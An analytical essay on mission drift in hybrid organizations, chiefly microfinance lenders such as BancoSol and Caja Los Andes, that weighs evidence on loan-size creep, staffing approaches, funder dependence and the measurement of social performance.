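# Mission drift in the study of hybrid organizations

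## Where the term came from: nonprofits and microfinance lenders

Mission drift is an organization's divergence from its main purpose. This wording follows Chris Cornforth, a British researcher on charity governance, in *Understanding and Combating Mission Drift in Social Enterprises* (2014). In this ordinary sense of the term, a charity or a lender starts out to do one thing and, over some years and often without anyone deciding it, ends up doing another. *Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao, 2019) uses the term differently, for a break that outsiders perceive between what an organization does and what they thought it stood for.

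Most research on drift concerns hybrid organizations, which combine elements of different kinds of organization, such as a charity and a business. A social enterprise is a hybrid that pursues a social purpose through trading. In *Cracking the organizational challenge of pursuing joint social and financial goals*, Battilana (2018) points out that cooperatives, hospitals and universities have been hybrids for centuries.

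A microfinance lender is the standard example. It makes very small loans to poor people, typically market traders or home producers who have no collateral and are ignored by ordinary banks, and it needs the interest to cover its costs. Its staff therefore work under two institutional logics, a market logic and a social welfare logic. An institutional logic is a socially shared set of beliefs and practices about which goals and methods are proper. Suppose a loan officer has an hour left in the day and two applicants: a shopkeeper who wants $600 and a street seller who wants $100. The paperwork takes about as long for either, and at the same rate the shopkeeper's loan earns six times the interest. An officer following the market logic would serve the shopkeeper first, while one following the social welfare logic would start with the street seller, whom the lender exists to help.

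A hybrid can drift away from its social goal or its commercial one, and Battilana counts the loss of either as failure. But the usual fear is that the commercial goal will displace the social one.

Sociologists had that fear long before anyone spoke of social enterprise. Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) described how the Tennessee Valley Authority, a New Deal agency with broad public aims, secured its survival by bringing powerful local farm interests into its decisions, and how those interests then skewed its policies. In *Leadership in Administration* (1957), in a passage Battilana quotes, he warned leaders that they would have to rise above a "cult of efficiency" if the organization was to fulfil its mission. In Selznick's account, organizations decay through reasonable concessions that each keep them running, and this can happen without anyone being greedy.

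The economist Burton Weisbrod stated the worry more precisely for American nonprofits in *The Pitfalls of Profits* (2004). A nonprofit that opens a business usually means to spend the proceeds on its mission, but Weisbrod argues that running the business changes the managers' incentives. For example, the director of a museum that comes to rely on its shop and ticketed exhibitions has a reason to prefer exhibitions that sell, and the trustees have a reason to prefer a director who is good at choosing them. The free school visits continue, but they compete for staff time with activities that bring in money. A legal ban on distributing profits to owners does not help much, because the pressure comes from the museum's need for the income.

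In *The Multiple Sources of Mission Drift* (2007), Marshall Jones extended the argument from customers to any dominant funder. A nonprofit that depends heavily on a government agency or a foundation can drift toward what that funder wants. If Jones is right, a museum that gives up commercial income may still drift, because it may come to depend on another funder instead.

### BancoSol and the growing loan

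In microfinance the worry attached itself to a number that lenders already recorded, the size of the average loan. In 1992 a Bolivian nonprofit called PRODEM turned its urban lending into a commercial bank, BancoSol, and Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance mission drift?*, trace the industry's concern with drift to that conversion. An early and careful study of the bank came from Ohio State University. Gonzalez-Vega, Schreiner and colleagues (1996), in *BancoSol*, warned of "loan-size creep", in which a lender grows through larger loans to wealthier clients when it could have grown through more clients of the intended kind. (They also mention that PRODEM's American government donor had wanted to see its loan portfolio grow fast, which rather supports Jones.)

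On its face the record looked bad. PRODEM's average outstanding balance was $124 in 1987 and $162 in 1991. BancoSol's was $250 in 1992 and $542 in 1994, after correction for inflation. The bank also had a motive. Write L for the total amount on loan, N for the number of loans and C for total costs. Then

L/C = (N/C) × (L/N)

The amount lent per dollar of cost equals the number of loans per dollar of cost multiplied by the average loan. Between 1992 and 1994, BancoSol's costs grew faster than its number of loans, so loans per $100 of cost fell from 0.67 to 0.41. Lending per $100 of cost still rose from $167 to $224, but only because the average loan more than doubled. These larger loans kept the bank profitable. Weisbrod would later describe this kind of financial pressure.

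Gonzalez-Vega and colleagues nevertheless concluded that drift had not occurred. Their argument depends on why loans get bigger. A lender may have changed its policy to seek wealthier customers. It may have started a borrower with a small loan out of caution, then learned over successive loans how much that borrower can repay. Or the borrower's business may have grown. Only the policy change threatens the mission, and each cause should affect loan sizes differently. A new policy should make new clients' first loans larger. Learning should make a borrower's loans grow quickly at first, then more slowly as they approach the amount the borrower can repay. Any growth after that should reflect the borrower's own success.

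The economists had loan histories from a survey of 259 borrowers. Second loans were on average 70 percent larger than first loans, and third loans were 58 percent larger than second loans. The next three increases were 41, 22 and 5 percent. At these rates, a borrower who starts at $100 reaches about $485 by the sixth loan, even if the bank keeps serving the same sort of client. First loans averaged $96 in 1991, rose to $170 in 1994 and fell back to $108 in 1995. New clients were then starting at close to the 1991 level, and the economists attributed most of the portfolio's growth to established clients taking larger loans.

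This is decent evidence, and better than much of what came later, because it covers new clients separately, but it is weaker than the unqualified conclusion suggests. First loans rose by more than three quarters between 1991 and 1994, and the economists accept that policy was the reason, since the bank had more money to lend and lent it. Loans to the larger customers grew faster than the rest. The retreat of 1995 followed a rise in late payments, so prudence explains it at least as well as loyalty to the poor. The economists separate these causes using assumptions they call non-testable, because researchers do not know what a borrower could have repaid and the lender knows it only imperfectly. The data also come from a survey of clients, which is a poor way to find people the bank turned away.

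Whether BancoSol drifted also depends on what its mission was. In the Spanish edition of the study, González Vega, Schreiner and colleagues (1996) add that the bank's clients were poor but not among the poorest Bolivians, and that its owners argued constantly about how poor the clients ought to be. Navajas, Meyer and colleagues (1996), in *Poverty and Microfinance in Bolivia*, found much the same in a sample of clients from five Bolivian lenders. If BancoSol never set out to serve the poorest, then not serving them was not mission drift. Readers who assumed a more ambitious mission judged the bank more harshly. Armendáriz and Szafarz (2011), in *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions*, report that Paul Mosley concluded in 1996 that BancoSol had deviated from its mission by making larger loans to wealthier clients to support itself.

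### What a larger average loan can mean

Researchers call the poverty of a lender's clients its depth of outreach. They usually infer it from the lender's average loan size, taking smaller loans to mean poorer clients. This is convenient because every lender knows its average loan size, but few know their clients' incomes. Armendáriz and Szafarz argue that average loan size cannot support the conclusions that studies of mission drift draw from it.

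They distinguish three reasons why the average loan size might rise. Under progressive lending, existing clients who repay on time qualify for larger loans. Under cross-subsidization, the lender takes on better-off clients, whom banks have also neglected, and uses the earnings to serve more poor ones. Both fit the lender's social purpose, so they reserve the term "mission drift" for the third case, in which the lender takes on better-off clients because they are profitable, and these clients crowd out the poor.

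An analyst cannot tell from average loan size alone whether a lender has dropped poor clients. Suppose a lender has 1,000 borrowers with loans of $100 each. The average rises to $150 if every loan grows to $150, or if the lender replaces 100 of these borrowers with people who borrow $600 each. It rises to $149.95 if the lender keeps all its borrowers and adds 111 who borrow $600 each. Only the replacement shuts out any poor clients.

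Other simple statistics do not reliably detect displacement. The median loan is $150 under progressive lending and $100 in the other two cases, so it identifies progressive lending but cannot separate replacement from addition. The number of $100 loans does separate those two (900 under replacement, 1,000 under addition), but it falls to zero under progressive lending, where the lender has done nothing wrong. To detect displacement, an analyst has to follow the borrowers, or at least know who the new ones are.

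According to González Vega and colleagues, about three quarters of BancoSol's loans were very small, and the much smaller number of large loans probably helped pay for them. If so, even a deliberate search for larger borrowers might have been a way to subsidize the small loans rather than a sign of mission drift.

Armendáriz and Szafarz back the distinction with a small model. A lender has a fixed sum of money and wants to reach as many people as it can. Serving a poor client costs γ₁. Serving a better-off client costs a smaller amount, γ₂, but that client has no use for a loan below some minimum s. The poor will take a loan of any size, so the lender makes those loans tiny, and a poor client uses up little more than γ₁ of the budget. A better-off client uses up γ₂ + s. The lender then serves only the group that is cheaper per client. Armendáriz and Szafarz infer that differences in cost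 are not enough to explain drift. That inference seems a little hasty, since cost alone makes their lender abandon the poor entirely when γ₂ + s is less than γ₁. The lender is still pursuing its stated aim of reaching as many people as possible, but a donor who cares about poverty may still be dissatisfied.

The model becomes more useful once a better-off client counts as only a fraction δ of a poor one. A lender can then end up with a mixed clientele in two ways. The lower cost of better-off clients may exactly offset their lower weight, which happens when (γ₂ + s)/δ = γ₁. Or better-off clients may bring in more than they cost, making γ₂ + s negative. In that case even a lender that cares only about the poor (δ = 0) will want them, because they pay for the rest. The two portfolios can look alike from outside, so a mixed clientele alone may not show why a lender serves better-off clients.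 The model covers a single period and largely ignores repayment, so it should not be used to set lending policy.

Average loan size can also mislead when lenders work in different countries. Armendáriz and Szafarz compared the world's ten largest microfinance lenders. The four that named poverty reduction as their main mission, all of them Asian, had an average loan of about $175 in 2007, against $1,065 for the other six. But several of the six worked in richer countries, where any given loan buys less. As a share of income per head, using figures for 2006, the average loan was about 25 percent for the four and 35 percent for the six.

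A difference in average loan size between two lenders also doesn't show that either has drifted, because they may have started with different aims. CGAP's *Commercialization and Mission Drift* (2001), a survey of Latin America by a donor consortium housed at the World Bank, put the average balance at regulated lenders at about $800, against $322 at unregulated nonprofits. It attributed the gap partly to the lenders' histories. The older lenders, which later became regulated, had set out to create jobs by financing small businesses in the cities, while many of the newer nonprofits followed Asian village programs and sought out very poor women from the beginning. The survey does, however, make the Ohio State economists' conclusion about BancoSol less certain. In 1996 they put the bank's average loan at just over half of Bolivia's output per head. By 1999 the average balance at Bolivia's converted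 lenders, including BancoSol, was 89 percent of national income per head.

### Yunus's accusation and the cross-country tests

The most famous charge of mission drift came from Muhammad Yunus, who founded the microfinance lender Grameen Bank in Bangladesh and shared the Nobel Peace Prize with it. In 2011 he wrote in the *New York Times* that profit-seeking lenders were showing "a worrying 'mission drift'". According to Grimes and colleagues, he accused several lenders of turning toward profitability and away from serving the poor. He had held for years that better-off clients crowd out poorer ones in any credit scheme. By then, critics' favourite example was Compartamos, a Mexican lender that had begun as a nonprofit. Mersland and Strøm report that its sale of shares to the public made a handful of people $450 million. Armendáriz and Szafarz put its revenue from lending, a rough guide to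 its interest rate, at 68 percent of its loans.

Yunus's complaint thus has two parts, but the statistical tests can examine only the claim that poorer clients lose their place. A lender can keep making tiny loans to poor clients while charging them 68 percent interest. Armendáriz and Szafarz note that the literature on drift leaves out interest rates, and their own model does too.

Mersland and Strøm found little support for that claim. They used data on 379 lenders in 74 countries from 1998 to 2008. Rating agencies had collected the data, which makes them more trustworthy than the lenders' own reports. The average loan was under $750 and the median $332, after adjustment for purchasing power. Neither figure rose over the period, even though income per head in developing countries nearly doubled, and older lenders did not make larger loans than younger ones. Group lending and rural lending,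 two other signs of a poor clientele, became more common. The only sign of drift was a weaker preference for lending to women.

Mersland and Strøm then asked which lenders make larger loans. Average loan size rose with profit per client, as Yunus would expect, but it rose more strongly with cost per client. They conclude that a lender worried about drift should focus more on its efficiency than on its commercial status. The advice is sensible, but the regression is weaker support for it than it looks, because they derived their equation by rearranging a bank's profit function and dividing by the number of clients, which builds in some link between loan size, profit and cost. They use earlier years' figures and country data to separate cause from effect, but concede that the country data are weak for this purpose.

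The study counts any rise in the average loan as drift, even one that comes from clients' success, so its test should err on the side of finding drift. It found none, which is some evidence against drift. But the number of borrowers at these lenders was growing by 44 percent a year, and new borrowers start with small loans, which pull the average down. In the earlier example, a lender replaced 100 poor clients and its average loan rose to $150. If it also signed up 1,000 newcomers at $50 each, the average would return to $100 and no longer show the displacement. The average can therefore stay flat across a fast-growing industry even if particular lenders are crowding out many poor clients.

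Earlier and later work is similarly mixed. In a 2007 study of 124 lenders in 49 countries, Robert Cull, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Jonathan Morduch found that a lender could pursue financial goals aggressively and still keep to its mission. Two years later they linked commercialization to larger loans and less attention to women. In *Taking Trade-offs Seriously* (2018), Tyler Wry and Eric Yanfei Zhao examined how the intensity of a lender's social outreach relates to its financial sustainability. They treat the answer as dependent on the lender's setting. If so, a worldwide average may hide places where the poor do lose out.

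Research from the 2020s has not settled the question. Serrano-Cinca and co-authors accept that some institutions have abandoned their mission but, citing Shakil Quayes (2021) and others, doubt that the problem affects the whole industry. The case for drift looks strongest among lenders that, like BancoSol, converted from nonprofit to for-profit status. After converting, lenders tend to make larger loans, and women tend to make up a smaller share of their borrowers. Even these changes do not establish that poor borrowers lost their loans, for the reasons Armendáriz and Szafarz give. Mersland and Strøm suggest that future studies measure the loans that new customers receive, or the share of clients below a fixed poverty line. The Ohio State economists had already measured new customers' loans in 1996, in a study of one bank and 259 borrowers.

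## 2010: Hiring and training in two Bolivian microfinance organizations

In *Building sustainable hybrid organizations*, Battilana and Dorado (2010) compared two Bolivian pioneers of commercial microfinance, BancoSol and Caja Los Andes. They asked how an organization can keep combining banking with development work when nobody has yet worked out how to run one that does both. They concluded that it needs a common organizational identity, a shared view among its members of what is central, distinctive and lasting about it. In their view, hiring and socialization are the crucial early means of building that identity. Socialization is the training and daily experience through which new staff take on an organization's values and ways of working.

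### Lenders without a model

PRODEM, the nonprofit from which BancoSol grew, began in 1986 as a joint project of Bolivian business leaders and ACCION International, an American nonprofit that supplied the lending method. According to *Banco Solidario S.A.*, a business-school case on the bank (Caballero, Melgarejo and Ogliastri, 2016), PRODEM was covering its costs by 1991 and demand for its loans was growing at a rate of 50 percent, but it could not legally take deposits or borrow in the money market. So the board moved $1.4 million of loans and the six most developed branches into a new commercial bank, in exchange for 41 percent of the shares. About half of PRODEM's staff also moved to the bank.

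The work these people did had no obvious precedent. BancoSol lent to groups of three to six borrowers who guaranteed one another's debts, starting with two-month loans of $50 to $100 each. Its credit advisors walked the neighbourhoods to find clients and met every group weekly. Payments were due on Monday, and on Tuesday the advisors visited the groups that had not paid. Much of this credit control took place at market stalls. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Turning a Profit by Helping the Poor* describes how awkward the job was both for politically radical social workers, who had not expected to work for a bank, and for bankers, who had not expected to hold meetings in a crowded market.

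Caja Los Andes reached the same point three years later. In 1995 the Bolivian government created a new kind of licence, the private financial fund, for lenders that specialized in small borrowers. Los Andes was the first to get one, and it opened that July with the loans and methods of a nonprofit called ProCredit.

### Two ways to staff a hybrid

BancoSol followed what Battilana and Dorado call the integration approach. It hired people with skills in finance or in development, then trained them in the bank's mission so that each group would come to accept the half of the job that was new to it. The approach was attractive because recruits who could already read accounts or run a community meeting were useful in their first week. BancoSol needed such people because it was growing quickly. It opened 24 branches between 1993 and 1995, and Caballero and colleagues put the growth of its loan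 portfolio at close to 40 percent a year from 1992 to 1997.

Los Andes followed the apprenticeship approach. Battilana recalls that it hired university graduates with essentially no professional experience, to avoid conflict between people already attached to social work or to finance. It then trained them to do a loan officer's job well. This approach is slower, because the recruits know very little and someone has to teach them. If an experienced officer can train one newcomer a year, the staff can at most double in that year, however many people want loans.

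The quicker method caused problems later. At BancoSol, former social workers stressed access to credit for the poor, former bankers stressed repayment and profit, and the disagreements became personal. If a street seller has missed two payments, for example, the former banker wants to collect and the former social worker wants to give her time. Either may be right, but each has spent years among colleagues who would think less of anyone who chose the other course, so the argument soon becomes personal. Officers who think of themselves first as microfinance loan officers can disagree just as sharply and still settle the matter as a question about one loan. Battilana and Dorado think a common identity matters because it keeps staff from forming subgroups whose rivalry they expect would make the combination of logics untenable.

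Training people in the mission did not produce agreement about it. The mission was to lend to poor entrepreneurs and cover the costs of doing so, and a banker and a social worker can both endorse that while each thinks mainly of one half. The recruits at Los Andes learned something more definite, how to assess borrowers and follow up late payments, and they learned it before they had a competing method to defend. A 57-page version of *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* adds that hiring and socialization can reduce the tension between logics only up to a point, a caution that summaries of the study tend to omit.

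### Conflict is not drift

Mission drift is connected to the question of whether hybrids can last. If the bankers at a microfinance lender win every argument, the lender will probably drift. When Gibson (2013), in *Research finds rising numbers of 'hybrid organizations' across sectors*, asked Battilana what difficulties hybrids face, Battilana moved directly from the accusation of drift to whether hybrids can last or will slowly turn into ordinary businesses or charities.

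Holding a hybrid together and keeping it on mission are still different outcomes, and Battilana and Dorado studied the first. A lender whose staff argue bitterly for years may continue to serve the people it was set up to serve, and the argument may even be the reason it does. A lender can also drift without any internal conflict. The apprenticeship approach carries this risk, because loan officers who learn that good work means few overdue loans may come to care mostly about repayment. Selznick's warning about a "cult of efficiency" applies even to an organization with no factions. In Battilana's later account of Los Andes, each loan advanced the social mission provided that the lender did not put profit ahead of its clients' well-being, which neither hiring policy can guarantee.

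So the study supports a claim about cohesion. It bears on mission drift only if cohesion helps keep an organization faithful to its mission, and that would need a separate test.

### BancoSol's decline and recovery

Even the claim about cohesion rests on two organizations, and they differed in much besides recruitment. Los Andes also gave its internal units joint responsibility for social and commercial work, and tied incentives to both. BancoSol had a different history, different owners and three more years in the market. With only two cases, a researcher can't separate the effect of hiring from the effects of the other differences.

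BancoSol's crisis gives some idea of how many other factors were involved. Between 1996 and 1998, consumer lenders began lending to Bolivia's market stallholders. They paid their agents commission on the amounts lent, and many small traders took on more debt than they could repay. The economy then slowed sharply. Caballero and colleagues give the following returns on equity (profit as a percentage of the owners' capital).

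| | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BancoSol | 9.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 13.3 | 20.9 |
| Private financial funds | n/a | 3.8 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 12.7 | 15.8 |
| Rest of the financial system | 8.4 | −9.6 | −4.3 | 0.7 | 2.8 | −1.2 |

BancoSol's collapse looks much less unusual when compared with other Bolivian lenders. In 2000 it earned slightly more than the private financial funds as a group, which included Los Andes, while the rest of the financial system lost heavily. BancoSol's share of loans in arrears peaked in 2001 at 14.7 percent, compared with 12.1 percent for the funds and 16.3 percent for the other banks.

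A direct comparison with Los Andes is more favorable to Battilana and Dorado. A table in the same case shows Los Andes earning a 15.1 percent return on equity, against BancoSol's 1.7 percent. The column is dated 2000, but its BancoSol figures match the bank's accounts for 2002, so the date is almost certainly wrong. FIE, another Bolivian fund that had grown out of a nonprofit, had an even higher return, 17.6 percent. A fuller test would require knowing how FIE hired.

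The managers who took over at BancoSol in 2000 had other explanations for its troubles. The bank had introduced loans to individuals in July 1999, and the new chief executive, Kurt Koenigsfest, said that most credit advisors did not know how to judge whether an individual could repay. Most of them had degrees in social science and had worked with groups that vouched for their own members. His complaint was about skill, and it would apply even if there had been no conflict among the staff.

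There were factions too, though they did not divide neatly into former bankers and former social workers. New shareholders wanted to move up to small and medium-sized firms. ACCION and its allies wanted new products for the existing market. A group of activists in middle management wanted to keep PRODEM's original formula. The third group fits Battilana and Dorado's account fairly well. The first two were fighting over ownership and strategy, and no policy for recruiting loan officers could have prevented or resolved that dispute.

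Hard times may also expose divisions that growth had hidden. According to IESE Business School's summary of statistical research on new banks, founding teams that mixed financial and community-minded members were more likely to open a bank in stable periods, and more likely to split and give up in turbulent ones. That research concerns founders rather than loan officers, but the pattern resembles BancoSol's. The bank grew very rapidly for five years with a mixed staff, and its worst trouble came with the recession. On this reading, Battilana and Dorado's integration approach is risky in a downturn rather than bound to fail.

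BancoSol's recovery complicates matters further, because the bank's new hiring followed neither of the two policies. In July 2001 the board decided to stay with very small businesses and accept lower short-term profits for the sake of solvency. Koenigsfest's team expanded the range of loans from two products to seven, wrote off almost $14 million in bad loans (nearly as much as the bank's entire equity) and renegotiated its rents. The number of credit advisors fell by a third between 1999 and 2001. When the bank recruited again, it wanted graduates in management, economics, commercial engineering or finance with at least a year of relevant experience. It was no longer mixing bankers with social workers, and it was not looking for novices either. By 2004 its return on equity had overtaken that of Los Andes, which stood at 12.4 percent.

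Recruiting from one side also prevents factions, as a defender of Battilana and Dorado could reply, but it does so by letting one logic win, which is what people who worry about drift fear. Some evidence on whether BancoSol drifted comes from 2004, when its managers began measuring their customers' poverty from household income and spending, close to the measure that Mersland and Strøm would later recommend. They classed 54.6 percent of all customers and 57.6 percent of new customers as below the poverty line, compared with a national poverty rate of 63 percent. A bank that had abandoned the poor would not have so many poor customers, and the slightly higher share among new customers is mildly reassuring. But there are no earlier figures for comparison, so we can't tell whether the share had fallen since 1992, and the bank did the counting itself.

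At the end of 2025, BancoSol had more than 2.4 million clients and $2,676 million in loans (BancoSol, 2026). GABV's *BancoSol certified Top Employer 2026 for second consecutive year* (2026) puts its staff at more than 4,400, up from 592 in 2004. Los Andes became a full bank in January 2005, as part of ProCredit, an international group of 18 financial institutions. By the middle of that year, its loans ranged from $50 to $750,000. A loan of $750,000 is far larger than a market trader would need, but the lender's stated objective had included medium-sized firms, so the size of the loan does not by itself prove drift. The title of a later conference paper by Dorado (2018) describes ProCredit as "staying on course" while it "disaffiliates from microfinance". Los Andes, which had the more cohesive staff, thus ended up in a group that left microfinance, and whether that counts as drift depends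 on how one defines the original mission.

### Professionalization in the usual sense

In Battilana and Dorado's account, people arrive as bankers or social workers and bring those occupational identities to work. By contrast, researchers on charities usually use "professionalization" to mean the spread of trained managers and formal planning. The standard reference is Hwang and Powell (2009), *The Rationalization of Charity*, which studied 200 nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area and looked for strategic plans, independent audits, numerical evaluation of programs and the use of consultants. Charities with paid staff and full-time managers used these methods more. Executives with management training promoted them, while executives from older professions such as medicine or law were no keener on them than those with no credentials.

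The two processes can threaten a mission in different ways. Battilana and Dorado describe the danger of one occupational group defeating the other. Professionalization in Hwang and Powell's sense can change an organization's work without such a conflict. Managers adopt plans and targets for sensible reasons, and the activities that fit the targets gradually take up more of the day. But Hwang and Powell measured only the use of these methods, and did not establish that charities using them had departed from their purposes.

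BancoSol after 2000 is a good example of this second process. The new managers had found regional offices setting their own interest rates and no records of staff holidays. They centralized the accounts, standardized the credit manual and had the board compare the bank's financial indicators with its competitors' every month. The case suggests that formal management does not always push out social purpose, because the same interest in measurement produced the count of poor customers, which gives outsiders much more reason to think that the bank was still serving them.

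### Mixed staffs elsewhere

The most important follow-up, *Harnessing Productive Tensions in Hybrid Organizations* (Battilana, Sengul, Pache and Model, 2015), makes mixing specialists look less dangerous. It covers work integration social enterprises in France, which hire people who have been unemployed for a long time, sell what these workers produce, and try to prepare them for ordinary jobs. Production supervisors want the workers on the line, while social workers want some of the same hours to help them with housing problems, health and CVs. Battilana reports that disputes over this time could come close to paralysing an enterprise.

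The four researchers used panel data, which tracked the same enterprises from 2003 to 2007, to examine the effect of "social imprinting", a founding team's early emphasis on the social mission. Social imprinting improved social performance directly, but it was also associated with lower economic productivity, which in turn weakened social performance. An enterprise that neglects its sales has less to spend on its workers. Early emphasis on the mission therefore helps overall only if the enterprise can limit the loss of productivity.

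The researchers compared cases to find out how some managed this. The successful arrangement kept social workers and production supervisors in separate roles and brought them together in what the researchers call spaces of negotiation, where they discussed trade-offs until they agreed. The enterprise employed specialists, as BancoSol had, but unlike BancoSol it expected them to disagree and gave them somewhere to do it. This claim has weaker support than the one about imprinting because it comes from the case comparison rather than the panel.

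I would be a mistake to conclude that BancoSol needed only a weekly meeting.

In a work integration enterprise, such as a French recycling workshop, the customers and the beneficiaries are different people, so one employee can look after sales while another looks after the workers. A microfinance borrower is both customer and beneficiary. Deciding what to do about the street seller's late payment is both a commercial and a social decision, which is hard to split between two officers. Los Andes's preference for people who could do both therefore makes more sense in lending than it would in work integration.

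Some hybrids also employ people who already hold both sets of values. Battilana describes Marya Besharov's 2014 study of an American natural foods retailer that had such people as managers, alongside "idealists" and "capitalists" on the shop floor. These managers calmed disputes between the two groups, and the company favoured them for promotion. BancoSol's mix of employees might have held together better with more managers like these, though there can't have been many to hire in Bolivia in 1992.

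The apprenticeship approach also rests on a doubtful assumption, that graduates without experience arrive without commitments. *Are Microfinance Loan Officers Closer to Banking Staff or to Non-profit Workers?* starts from the observation that businesses tend to attract ambitious people who want high salaries, while nonprofits attract people more concerned with helping others. If so, the pay a lender sets influences the values of the people it attracts, even those who have never held a job. BancoSol paid its advisors about as much as development organizations did, and commercial banks offered more once bonuses were included. Some of the apparent effect of training may therefore come from differences in who applied.

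Recent work has moved from hiring toward culture, the norms and values that govern how people behave at work. Battilana argues that hybrids able to keep both goals share a culture of bringing tensions into the open and dealing with them, and that various combinations of recruitment, training and structure can produce it. *Organizing logic multiplicity in hybrid organizations* (Pinz, 2024) compares seven Peruvian and seven Bolivian nonprofit microfinance lenders and also proposes culture as a main source of stability. Fourteen lenders are a considerably better sample than two, but such a culture is easy to recognize in an organization that has already survived its tensions, so the explanation risks merely describing success. A convincing test would assess the culture of many lenders in good times, then follow them through a crisis like Bolivia's to see which ones stopped serving the poor.

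## 2014: Funders, performance measures and boards

A hybrid has much less control over who will pay for its work than over whom it hires. Cornforth's 2014 conceptual paper looks for the causes of drift in these outside relationships. Drawing on existing theories and case studies, Cornforth traced drift to heavy dependence on one provider of resources and to the demands of competing institutional environments.

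### When a funder has power

Resource dependence is an organization's reliance on outsiders for money or other necessities, which gives them power over it. The organization theorists Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued in 1978 that this dependence is stronger when the resource is more important, the provider has more control over its use, and there are fewer other sources.

Suppose a charity helps people who have slept rough for years to find work, and 70 percent of its income comes from a city contract. It would close without the money, and nobody else nearby buys this service. The city sets the terms and pays for each person who starts a job within three months. A caseworker with one free place now has a reason to give it to someone who lost a flat last week and will probably find work within three months anyway. If the same 70 percent came from an unrestricted legacy, the charity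 would need it just as badly, but nobody could attach a target to it. If a second city offered a contract with a two-year target, the charity would be freer to argue with the first. Jones had warned that a dominant funder can pull a nonprofit off course, and three conditions help to predict when it will: the nonprofit depends on the money, the funder controls the terms, and there is no alternative funder.

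A survey in *Stand and Deliver* (2007), a report by the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, suggests that such pressure is common. Only 26 percent of charities that delivered public services agreed that they were free to make decisions without pressure to conform to funders' wishes. Charities that delivered these services were also less likely than others to say that their mission, rather than the funding on offer, determined their activities. But these answers describe pressure, which a charity can feel and still resist. The comparison with other charities is also hard to interpret, because charities that are more willing to adapt their activities to funding may be more likely to bid for public contracts.

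### Competing demands and Young's model

A hybrid can drift even if no single funder dominates it. It deals with banks, customers, social workers and public agencies, each with its own idea of a proper organization, and it adopts the practices they expect in order to win their trust. Battilana gives the example of Oftalmología salauno, a Mexican enterprise founded to provide good, low-cost eye care. Several foundations and public authorities distrusted it because it meant to make a profit, while commercial investors wanted robust profit projections. An enterprise in this position may gradually change its work to suit whichever group it needs most that year.

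Cornforth also draws on a model by Dennis Young, an American economist who studies nonprofits. In Young's model, a hybrid that balances its two purposes is less stable than one in which either purpose dominates. The balanced hybrid is like a ball on a ridge between two valleys. A small push sends it down one side, while a ball already in a valley rolls back after the same push.

This could happen through appointments, for example. Suppose five bankers and five social workers sit on a board that fills its own vacancies by majority vote. If one social worker leaves, the bankers outnumber the social workers five to four and can fill that vacancy and every later one with another banker. On a board of nine bankers and one social worker, a single departure changes very little.

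The model allows drift toward either the social or the commercial side. If a banker had left first, the enterprise might have moved toward charity, and perhaps toward insolvency. An enterprise can also become more stable by drifting from its mission, as when it moves from the ridge into the commercial valley.

### How drift looks in different hybrids

Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair (2014), in *The governance of social enterprises*, distinguish two ideal types of hybrid. A differentiated hybrid keeps its commercial and social activities separate, while an integrated hybrid pursues both purposes through the same activity. The museum whose shop pays for free school visits is differentiated. A microfinance lender is integrated, because its customers are also the people it exists to help. Marta Maretich's *How Social Enterprises Can Protect Mission and Deliver Profit*, a summary of the paper for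 practitioners, explains how drift would look in each type.

When a differentiated hybrid drifts, less of its profit reaches the beneficiaries. Suppose the museum shop makes a profit of $200,000 a year, all of which pays for school visits. The director then cuts spending on the visits to $50,000 and puts the rest into a second shop, promising that the children will benefit later. Three years later, the two shops make $350,000 a year and the visits still get $50,000. The accounts show that the share of profit going to the mission has fallen from 100 percent to 14 percent.

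Drift is harder to spot in a lender. If it raises its minimum loan to $300, a street seller who wants $100 has to go elsewhere, but the accounts still show a microfinance lender making small loans. Its commercial activity no longer serves its intended social purpose. Maretich therefore recommends different monitoring for each organization. The museum's board should compare profits with the benefits they pay for, and watch the managers who divide the money. The lender's board needs information from the field on whether loan officers approach the intended clients and whether the loans leave those clients worse off.

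Many hybrids fall between the types. In a French recycling workshop, for example, the production line both earns money and trains the workers, while the social workers' sessions earn nothing. Jakob and Sundermeier (2025), in *A taxonomy of hybrid value logics*, criticize the wider research for often assuming that all social enterprises combine their logics in the same way. Goals, practices and beliefs may each be combined to a different degree. Distinguishing two types is better than assuming one, but a board would still have to work out which of its organization's activities could drift, and how.

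### Accountability and what gets counted

Ebrahim and colleagues identify two accountability problems. A hybrid must account for two kinds of performance, and it must answer to several principal stakeholders, the parties with a leading claim on it.

Battilana describes a conflict between two kinds of performance at Avante, a Brazilian microfinance provider. More borrowers defaulted than Avante had expected. Managers could raise interest rates, which would make clients pay for the shortfall, or hold rates steady and accept lower profits. They held rates steady, expecting new mobile technology to restore profitability within months, and it did. The decision is to their credit, but if they were confident about the technology, they expected to give up profit only briefly. A lender without that prospect would face a much harder choice.

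Having several stakeholders makes the problem worse because they have unequal power. A bank can call in its loan, and a foundation can decline to renew its grant. The street seller the lender turned away has no contract with it and no vote, and she may never learn that it had meant to serve people like her. When funders and the people the mission is for want different things, resource dependence gives managers a reason to favor the funders.

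Financial results are also easier to measure. Accountants have standard rules for them, and a manager can compare return on assets or sales with those of other firms. Battilana notes that social performance lacks a ready set of comparable indicators, and that the causes of social problems are often uncertain. Financial targets are easier to enforce too, since a loan agreement can let the lender demand repayment if profit falls below a stated level. Few contracts give anyone a similar right when a social result falls short.

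Suppose the recycling workshop takes on 50 unemployed people a year and 30 of them find jobs. If 20 would have found work without it, the workshop has helped 10. Now suppose it selects 50 people with better prospects, and 45 find jobs, but 40 would have found work anyway. The placement rate has risen from 60 to 90 percent, but the workshop has helped only five people. A manager who watched the placement rate would think the mission was going very well. To find out that the workshop was helping fewer people, the manager would need to estimate how many would have found work without it, which is far more expensive than counting placements.

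In their abstract, Ebrahim and colleagues treat performance as something hybrids must account for, and they give boards the task of ranking and aligning objectives so that the organization does not drift. They do not claim there that measures cause drift. In Maretich's summary, the danger comes from financial pressure and from commercial activity that misses its social target, and measurement is part of the remedy. IESE Insight, a business-school publication, comes closer to blaming measures. It quotes the saying "What gets measured gets done" and says that economic goals are easier to adhere to because they are easier to measure.

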